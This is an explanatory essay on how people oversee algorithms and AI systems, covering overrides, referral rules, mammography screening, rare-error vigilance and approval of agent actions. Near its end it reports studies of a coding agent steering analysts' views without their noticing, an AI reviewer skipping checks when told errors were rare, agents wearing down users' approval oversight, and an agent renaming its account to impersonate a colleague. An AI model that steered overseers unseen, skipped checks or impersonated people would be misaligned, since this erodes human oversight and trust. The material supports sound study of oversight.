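Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average their own forecast with an algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they have information that the algorithm lacks.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas next week, and the manager's own guess is 140. If the guess reflects a street festival that the algorithm has no data on, the manager should stay near 140. If it is only a hunch, the manager should move to about 100. A manager who always averages the two numbers will order 120 and be wrong by 20 in both situations. This manager relies on the algorithm too much when its data leave out a relevant fact and too little when they include all of them.

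In an online experiment where people forecast demand for 20 products, this habit increased forecasting error by 20 to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced error by 25%. In a third, teaching participants to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for facts it lacked reduced error by 34%.

A list of inputs is a much simpler explanation than a chart of Shapley values. The employee can see from the list that the model has no information about this morning's phone call, but not why the model passed the payment.

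### Catching a wrong score

People can do well when they have their own access to the facts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives an example from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused the tool to display miscalculated scores for some reports.

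The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. They probably followed wrong scores less often because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which could make a wrong score seem out of place.

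This is some of the most encouraging field evidence for overrides, but it comes from an accident at one agency, not an experiment. The error was also easier for staff to catch than some others, because people who can see the original records are well placed to notice when software has miscalculated a score. They may have no such advantage when the software works properly but the model misjudges an unusual family.

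Access to the facts is not always enough. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a piece of student work. The work had five parts, and a list stated which were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 in one version, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 in another, making it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had.

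A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would have been three points off the fair mark. When teachers believed a colleague had given the harsh mark, their final marks were off by about 1.4 points on average. When they believed an AI system had given it, the error was 22% larger, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. For the lenient mark, it made no detectable difference whether teachers believed a colleague or an AI system had given it.

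Teachers thus let many obvious errors stand whichever label they saw, and the AI label made this worse only when the error hurt the student. Fraud screening is very different from marking, so the pattern may not carry over. If it did, the bank's staff would be slower to release honest payments the model had flagged, but no worse at stopping frauds it had approved.

### When the expert adopts the AI system's view

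The teachers saw a mark that they could accept or reject, but people who work with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks, may absorb its opinion without separately deciding to accept it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work with a coding agent to estimate whether an advice programme had made farms more productive, and then to recommend whether to expand or end it.

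The task included four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent would argue for. The agent's arguments were honest, but the analysts did not know that its position had been chosen at random.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed, so forming a view first protected them only partly. When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent's direct effect on that recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have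 been due to chance.

The analysts did not err by following the agent, because both options were defensible, and the agent seems to have improved their work in other ways. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The trial was small, and the German news site KIberblick notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

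The result weakens the case for counting an expert's approval as a second opinion. If the bank's model and an employee both give a payment an 80% chance of being fraudulent, but the employee reached that estimate while discussing the payment with an AI agent that had seen the model's output, the combined estimate may be much closer to 80% than to the 94% that two independent estimates could justify. The problem grows if every employee uses the same agent, because ten people who share its blind spot may all approve the same fraudulent payment.

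### Who overrides well

People who override models well are hard to identify in advance. In the radiology experiment, 48% of radiologists improved on average with AI assistance. According to follow-up work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more. This makes sense, since anyone deciding whether to overrule a model has to judge how likely they are to be right.

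Familiarity with technology may not help either. Among the teachers who saw the harsh mark, the AI label clearly affected those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and had no clear effect on the others, but the differences between these groups were uncertain. In the Anthropic trial, research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably predict how far analysts followed the agent.

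Knowledge of the task can still make people check more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to finish less so that they could break the task into parts and examine the agent's output. A study of 20 people is only weak evidence, but it is compatible with the Anthropic result, because checking lets an expert find an invalid calculation but not determine which of two defensible methods is right.

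The bail and forecasting studies suggest that asking people to name a relevant fact the model lacks is a more practical test than checking their credentials. A bank could require employees to record that fact whenever they override the model, then compare the results for different kinds of reasons. Overrides based on "The supplier says it has not changed banks" would probably turn out much better than those based on "unusual amount". This would work for common reasons, but the most valuable ones may come up too rarely to measure.

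### As models overtake experts

A person's ordinary disagreement with a model becomes less useful as the model improves. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a model answers the same question, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often the person is right when the two disagree.

| Model's accuracy | Share of cases with disagreement | Person right when they disagree |
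|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 23% | 17% |
| 99% | 21% | 4% |

The person is equally skilled in all three rows, but in the bottom row, overriding the model in every disagreement would lead to 25 needless overrides for each error corrected. If the person and the model find the same cases difficult, as two readers of one X-ray often do, the person will be right even less often when they disagree.

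That ratio is impractical even when a missed fraud costs $5 million and a needless override only delays a payment. The bank's model is already about 99% accurate. An employee with 80% accuracy who reviewed all its payments would wrongly hold about 200,000 legitimate ones a year, and no bank could phone that many customers to find ten expensive frauds.

A weaker opinion can still improve a stronger one if the two are combined properly. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied predictions of neuroscience results, a task on which language models had overtaken experts. People contributed their judgments as evidence, and the decision came from a statistical rule that weighted each human or model judgment by its confidence. The rule was more accurate with the human judgments than without them. This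 works only if people are more confident when they are right and struggle with different cases from the model.

Progress of this kind does less to reduce the advantage people get from private information. A model that makes perfect use of the payment data still has no information about what the supplier said on the phone. But organisations can give models more data. CheXpert lacked the clinical histories mainly because such records are hard to assemble for training while protecting patients' privacy. The bank could feed transcripts of its customer calls into its fraud model, and its staff would then have an advantage only on facts that nobody had recorded, or that they could discover by making another call.

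## Sending uncertain cases to a person

Radiologists in one study combined an AI system's predictions with their own readings so poorly that the researchers suggested giving most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. A referral rule determines which cases go to each. An employee might do a lot of good by reviewing a well-chosen few thousand payments, even if the same employee would do harm by reviewing a million.

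### The cost rule

A sensible rule compares expected losses. The system refers a case to a person when

cost of an error × P(model is wrong) > cost of an error × P(person is wrong) + cost of the review

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule minimises the expected number of errors when reviews are free, and they note that a review cost is easy to add.

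Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, the person is wrong 10% of the time, and each review adds a loss of 0.05. The average loss on a referred case is then 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the person should get every case on which the model has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If the model picks the likelier of two answers, these are the cases where it gives each answer a probability between 15% and 85%. Referring a payment with a 30% chance of fraud halves the expected loss, but referring one with a 5% chance triples it.

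The 10% has to be the person's error rate on the cases sent to them, which are often hard for people too. If the person is wrong on 25% of those cases, the cutoff should be 30%. A bank that kept it at 15% would pay staff to decide some cases that the model is more likely to get right. The rule also needs accurate probabilities from the model, so the bank may have to correct them first.

### Learning where the person is weak

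A single error rate for each person is a crude measure, because one fraud investigator may be excellent with invoices and poor with card payments, while a colleague has the opposite strengths. In learned referral, the system estimates each person's strengths from records of past cases that include both the right answer and the person's answer.

Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding one output to the model. A model that chooses among several answers gets the further option "refer", and divides a total of 1 among all the options. The penalty on each training case is

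−log(share given to the right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share given to "refer")

The first part rewards the model for favouring the right answer. The second rewards it for favouring "refer", only on cases the person got right. Once trained, the system refers a case when "refer" has the largest share. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it refers the same cases as the cost rule with free reviews.

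Training the model and the referral rule together also lets a simple model specialise. If the investigators already handle invoices perfectly, the model doesn't need to fit invoices and can fit the other cases better. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that this makes the system fragile, because when the investigators are away, the model has to decide the cases it wasn't trained to fit.

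Alves and colleagues train the model separately from their estimate of each analyst's accuracy. Another program then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. In simulated reviews of fraud alerts, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. But the nine analysts in each team were also simulated, and real ones may make errors that are harder to predict.

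People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, where the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper presents a system that tracks whether a person's recent answers were right and refers fewer cases to them when their accuracy drops. In image-sorting tests with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of real annotators, it raised the combined accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a system that ignored time.

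The system gets feedback on the person only from the cases it refers. If it stops referring cases to someone who is tired, it cannot detect that they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest referring a few cases to check. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists such changes in expert behaviour among the things its analysis does not cover.

### Giving the person a short list

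A system can also send the person a list of plausible answers along with the case. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that they contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%.

Suppose the bank sorts its fraud alerts into four types: legitimate, stolen account, invoice fraud and manipulated customer. It takes 99 past alerts that the model did not train on and records the probability the model gave to the correct type for each. It ranks these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and finds that the 90th is 12%. For each new alert, it lists every type that the model gives a probability of at least 12%. If the model gives the four types 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, the list is "legitimate, stolen account". The bank might handle one-item lists automatically and send longer ones to an investigator.

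The 90% guarantee follows from how the probabilities rank. If the new alert comes from the same process as the old ones, the probability given to its right answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined group. There is therefore a 90% chance that this probability is among the top 90, in which case the right answer is on the list.

In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. A list's length shows how uncertain the model is. But as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, a list does not show which of its items is more credible. The investigator in the example would not learn that the model gave "legitimate" almost twice the probability of "stolen account".

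The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for rare ones such as fraud. If the method gave each of the bank's million payments a list containing only "legitimate", the lists would be right 99.9% of the time. The system could therefore meet a 99% guarantee while missing every fraud. The bank can fix this by setting a separate cutoff from known frauds, but the lists will then include "fraud" for many more honest payments.

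The guarantee also no longer holds after drift, because new cases don't come from the same process as the old ones. Suppose criminals invent a scam that comes to account for a fifth of all alerts, and the model always assigns the right answer for it a probability below 12%, which keeps that answer off the list. If nothing else changes, the share of lists containing the right answer falls from 90% to 72%. The lists may not get any longer, so the investigators may not notice the problem until outcomes come in.

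### A field test in breast screening

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of about 106,000 women. Half received standard screening. For the other half, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images.

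The system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For roughly the riskiest 1%, radiologists were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Examinations that the software failed to analyse went through standard double reading.

The main question was whether this would increase interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) answered this in The Lancet in January 2026. The table combines the two papers' results.

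| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers at screening, with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did.

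Interval cancers are a better measure of the most harmful misses than extra detections are. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra detections may be cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, perhaps at a later stage, or that would never have caused harm. The AI-supported group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

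At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether a model can safely clear women on its own. It also does not isolate the effect of allocating the readings, because the radiologists saw the risk scores and, on examinations scoring 8 or more, could turn on marks around suspicious areas after their own reading. They called back only 39% of the women the system placed in the riskiest group, so they did not simply follow it.

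The score directed second readers to the women most likely to have cancer, who did not necessarily have the most uncertain predictions. This makes sense when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but a cancer with a low score gets only one reader. Readers detected 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI-supported group, compared with 40 in the other group. The difference could also be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that did not find lower AI scores for this type.

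Other ways of using AI in screening have given different results. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study in which detection rose by 4% when AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a Korean study in which it rose by 13.8% when AI assisted a single radiologist. The review advises against averaging these results with the Swedish one because the studies addressed different questions.

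### How referral changes the mix of cases

Referral gives people an unusual selection of cases, which can affect their judgment. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three referral methods on chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When set to refer 10% of all cases, the methods referred 38 to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If collapsed lungs were equally rare in the test data, they would make up roughly 12 to 16% of the cases the radiologist saw.

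This enrichment might help, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). But Pesenti and colleagues found a different problem: people classified each type of galaxy less accurately when it was in the majority. They asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each type, while others saw a 90:10 split in one direction or the other. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the two types were equally common, but only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

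The prevalence effect would have produced more mistakes on the rare type. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. When the split was uneven, people who switched answers after a long run were more likely to be wrong. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of untrained people who received no feedback, so fraud investigators may behave differently. Still, a bank that estimates its staff's accuracy on an ordinary mix of payments could base its referral rule on the wrong figure. It could instead measure their accuracy on referred cases and, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest, warn them that the mix may be uneven.

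### Errors made with confidence

Under the cost rule with a 15% cutoff, the model keeps every case on which it is 99% confident. If it is wrong about one of them, no person will see the case before the decision takes effect. Punzi, Setzu and colleagues criticise referral systems in *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* because people have to accept blindly whatever the system does not refer.

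Referring only uncertain cases can miss errors even when the model's probabilities are accurate. The bank's model passes 989,110 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. If it gave every one of these payments a 0.01% chance of fraud, its probabilities would be about right on average, but it would still make 100 errors with 99.99% confidence. Lowering the cutoff to catch those errors would mean referring all 989,110 payments, because they would all have the same score.

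The bank can do better by putting the money at stake into the cost rule. Suppose a review costs $20 and an investigator who phones the customer or supplier would catch half of the frauds that the model passes. For a payment with a 0.01% chance of fraud, the review is worthwhile if

50% × 0.01% × amount > $20

which means that the bank should refer every such payment above $400,000. If there are 2,000 of these a year, including the ten $5 million frauds, the reviews will cost $40,000 and prevent about $25 million in losses. (These numbers are invented too.) The same model, with the same confident errors, now causes half as much damage from its worst misses.

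This rule works because the bank can see how much it might lose before it sends the payment. A hospital often can't tell from a scan which missed diagnosis would be the most harmful. Criminals who discover the limit can also split a theft into smaller payments. And the rule depends on very small probabilities being roughly right. If the model gives a fraudulent $5 million payment a one in 100 million chance of being fraud instead of one in 10,000, the calculated expected loss falls from $500 to five cents, and the bank will not refer the payment to a person.

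### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Another response to confident errors is to add an out-of-distribution detector, which checks whether a case resembles the data the model was trained on. One common type uses the numbers that represent each input inside a neural network. It measures how far a new case's numbers are from those of the training cases and refers the case to a person if the distance is large. Because it does not use the model's confidence, it can refer a case even when that confidence is 99%.

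Heart scans show why this could be useful. In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) tested two models that estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound videos. Ejection fraction is the percentage of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The training data for one model, EchoNet, included no scans made with a contrast agent, which doctors inject to make the chamber easier to see.

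On contrast scans, EchoNet gave estimates between 50% and 70% almost regardless of the true value. Its average error on these scans was about 15 percentage points, compared with about 7 overall. These patients had weaker hearts on average, so the model tended to give reassuring results to people who were more likely to need treatment.

Kabra and colleagues then tried withholding the estimates most likely to be wrong. Unlike a pure out-of-distribution detector, their method also uses the model's past errors. For each new video, it finds similar earlier ones and predicts the model's error from its errors on those. The table shows the average error in percentage points when the system keeps only the estimates with the lowest predicted error. PanEcho, the other model, had far more varied training data.

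| Share of estimates kept | EchoNet | PanEcho |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| 90% | 5.62 | 5.76 |
| 50% | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 3.93 | 4.45 |

Withholding a tenth of the estimates helped EchoNet a little and PanEcho not at all. Reducing the average error to 5 points would require withholding about 57% of EchoNet's estimates and 65% of PanEcho's, though both figures are very uncertain. A hospital would then need people to measure more than half of the scans. The results are averages, so they do not show how many of the worst errors the method would have stopped.

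The method worked best for both models when it measured similarity using EchoNet's internal representation. PanEcho's own representation gave no clear benefit, even for predicting PanEcho's errors. Kabra and colleagues suggest that the errors of a model trained on very varied data may be more scattered and so harder to predict. If so, such safeguards could become less effective as models improve.

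Detectors also flag many cases that are unusual but harmless. If the bank referred the strangest 1% of its payments, its staff would have 10,000 more to review each year, many from honest customers doing something for the first time. That 1% might not include a transfer by a manipulated customer, because such a transfer can look normal. To catch it, the bank would need to refer it for another reason, such as its size, or collect new data, such as whether the customer is on the phone while making the transfer.

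## Watching a running system for rare failures

Referral rules leave most cases with the model, so an organisation also needs someone to monitor the system as a whole. This job gets harder as the system improves and errors become rarer. If the model is wrong once in 100 cases, a monitor who reads 100 decisions a day will see about one error a day. If it is wrong once in 100,000 cases, the same person will see an error about once every four years and will have had no practice at recognising one.

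### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to supervise it and take over when it fails. The supervisors' skills fade because they no longer do the routine work, but they must handle the cases the machine could not, which need more skill than the routine work. People who supervise a highly automated process may therefore need more training than people who run it by hand.

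Supervisors also have to keep paying attention while nothing happens, which people do badly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline a loss of vigilance.

Mackworth's jumps were over in a moment, so anyone whose attention lapsed could not look again. A fraud investigator can look at a payment for as long as necessary, which makes the task easier, but people still miss rare targets even with unlimited time.

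### Missing what is rare

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Some of the extra misses may be slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can start pressing the button too soon.

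Slips are a less likely explanation for errors by professionals doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 healthy ones to the workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of images showing cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

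| | Hospital, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy images flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the hospital, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. Besides prevalence, the settings differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the laboratory readers less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers.

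Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such misses. Each case arouses some amount of suspicion. The amount is higher on average when a target is present, but some harmless cases look worse than some targets. The viewer reports a target when suspicion passes a cutoff, called the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion for targets and for harmless cases, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the cutoff's distance above the midpoint between those averages. If H is the share of targets that the viewer reports and F is the share of harmless cases that the viewer flags, then

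d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose an investigator catches 84% of frauds and flags 16% of honest payments. Sensitivity is then 2 and the criterion is 0. If the investigator becomes more reluctant to report fraud and the criterion rises to 1, they catch only 50% of frauds and flag about 2% of honest payments, even though they can still tell the two apart as well as before.

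Experiments suggest that rarity mostly affects the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their sensitivity did not clearly change. Professionals did not clearly differ from novices. The average shift may be too high because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

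The mammography results fit this pattern only partly. According to the formulas, the criterion rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the hospital, but sensitivity also fell from 1.8 to 1.4. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms in the hospital would have dropped to about 10% instead of 20%. The radiologists may therefore have found it harder to tell cancer from healthy tissue in the hospital, although 100 images are too few to be sure.

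Feedback can make the shift worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger change in the criterion in studies where people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback is about harmless cases, so people learn not to expect a target. This weakens the case for using outcome feedback to help people use explanations better. A bank that confirms thousands of honest payments to its investigators may improve their judgment of ordinary payments but make them slower to suspect a fraudulent one.

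Most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of cases, which is more often than expensive frauds occur. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game that included rarer targets found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with how the rarest items looked, which would be true of rare frauds as well.

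Being slow to report rare things is usually sensible. Someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a target only when

likelihood ratio of the evidence > (1 − p) / p

where p is the base rate. When errors have different costs, the right-hand side has to be multiplied by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

The bank's rule for referring large payments sends investigators 2,000 payments a year, including the ten $5 million frauds, so 0.5% of the referred payments are fraudulent. An investigator who treats all errors as equal should require evidence 199 times as likely under fraud as under a legitimate payment before acting. But if a false alarm costs $20 for a phone call and a missed fraud costs $5 million, the required ratio is 199 × 20 / 5,000,000, or about 0.0008. The investigator should then phone about almost every payment, including those that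 look fine.

People's instincts follow the 199 more closely than the 0.0008. The earlier calculation assumed that investigators would catch half of these frauds, saving $25 million. If rarity led them to catch only 30%, the rule would save $15 million. The bank could avoid much of this loss by requiring the phone call for every payment on the list, because investigators would then not have to decide whether to call.

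### When skipping the check makes sense

Reviewers may also check less because checking isn't worth their time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example in which a reviewer checks a brief containing nine figures from company accounts. Each figure takes three minutes to look up, so a full check takes 27 minutes. A wrong figure that gets past the reviewer costs ten hours, or 600 minutes, to put right later. Compared with checking nothing, the full check is worthwhile when

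P(the brief contains an error) × 600 > 27

or when more than 27/600 = 4.5% of briefs contain an error. If 2% do, a full check costs 27 minutes to prevent an average loss of 12. A reviewer who skips it is behaving sensibly, and will still let an error through in one brief in 50.

Reviewers can also check for longer or shorter periods. In a second model, Lijo assumes that an error takes κ minutes to find on average, and that the chance of not having found it yet falls exponentially with time. If an escaped error costs c minutes and a repair costs R, a reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute. At that point, the chance that an error is still there is

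κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The draft's original error rate does not appear in the formula. If drafts improve from 10% wrong to 2% wrong, a sensible reviewer spends less time on each, and the same share still go out with an error. The final work gets more accurate only once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and by then the reviewer has stopped checking. Quicker checks do reduce the errors that escape, which is another reason to give reviewers evidence they can verify in a minute.

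How much a reviewer checks, and so how many errors get through, depends on the reviewer's estimate of the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, so the result shows what the incentives imply but not how people behave. Lijo gave the model the costs above and 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When it knew the true rate, it checked every draft at least partly and let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the final briefs were wrong.

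To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below some level q, an organisation needs roughly 3/q checked cases in a row without an error. For a rate of 4.5%, that is 67 briefs. For a $5 million payment, where a $20 call catches half of frauds, skipping the call makes sense only if the chance of fraud is below about one in 125,000. To establish that, the bank would need to check some 375,000 similar payments and find them all legitimate, but it will never have that many.

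The bank should therefore keep checking such payments, but its investigators may disagree. Each check takes time from an investigator with a daily quota, while the bank bears the loss from missed fraud. If every call in a year turns out to be unnecessary, the investigator, and probably the investigator's manager, will see skipping calls as efficient.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing classifier

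*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether people monitoring an AI system notice when it breaks down completely. Forty-eight physicians listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. They first read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

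The researchers had written the advice themselves so that it would get worse in steps. Each block had ten recordings, five of normal hearts and five of abnormal ones, and the researchers had used a pilot study to match the blocks for difficulty. In the last block, all the advice was wrong, and the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had failed.

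| Recordings | Normal hearts the AI called abnormal | Abnormal hearts the AI called normal | AI's accuracy | Physicians' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 3 | 1 | 60% | Above the AI's, below their own without it |
| 21–30 | 3 | 2 | 50% | Above the AI's, below their own without it |
| 31–40 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 58% |

While the system worked well, the physicians would have done better to accept all its advice. Once it began to fail, they corrected some of its errors but would still have done better without it. By the last block, they were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

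Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. This requirement, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is meant to keep people from simply adopting the AI's view, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help. In the last block, however, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. This gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and the trial gives no sign that it helps.

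The accuracy of the physicians' first answers did not clearly change from block to block, even in the last one. They could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts, but after seeing the advice they replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to blame themselves for the disagreements. In Anthropic's trial with professional analysts, forming a view first likewise gave only partial protection against an agent's arguments.

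Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said that its reliability had fallen. The other 30 had worked through ten wrong recommendations in a row without reporting a decline. A physician who had noticed could have scored well in the last block by choosing the opposite of each recommendation.

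The trial has several limits. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, though experience made no clear difference to the results. Participants worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, with no patient to examine and no other test results. They all completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The mismatched pictures arrived together with the entirely wrong advice, so their effects can't be separated. Real malfunctions may also come and go or affect only some patients, which would probably make them harder to notice than this one. Busy wards are also more distracting than a laboratory.

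The failure in this trial was also far more frequent than the failures that matter most to the bank. Most physicians did not report a system whose accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, so a person reading individual decisions is very unlikely to notice that a model has started to miss one more payment in every 100,000.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents have turned many ordinary users into monitors. An agent that writes software or manages files takes dozens of steps and often has to stop and ask the user to approve one. In principle, this lets the user block a harmful action.

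*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents wear down human oversight. Users want to finish their own task, and each request for approval interrupts it. After many harmless requests, they stop reading closely, which developers call approval fatigue. For users who do try to keep up, plans, commands and intermediate results appear faster than they can read them. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan states or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

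Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents. People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it and become worse at judging the agent's work. Developers also train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could lead later agents to do careless work.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from users' own accounts and from research on other kinds of automation. It does not measure how many harmful requests people approve. The mechanism is still plausible, because people approving requests are looking for rare harmful ones, and checking takes time and almost never changes the outcome.

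Approving steps one at a time can also miss harmful mistakes that look harmless when they happen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company in which an agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for an answer for the remaining 81 turns. A supervisor who checked during those turns would have seen only an agent waiting for a reply.

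Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the typical run, the error that led to failure occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The runs come from public collections of older systems, so current agents may do better. Still, this suggests that a human supervisor would gain more by checking the plan early and then looking for contradictions than by approving every command.

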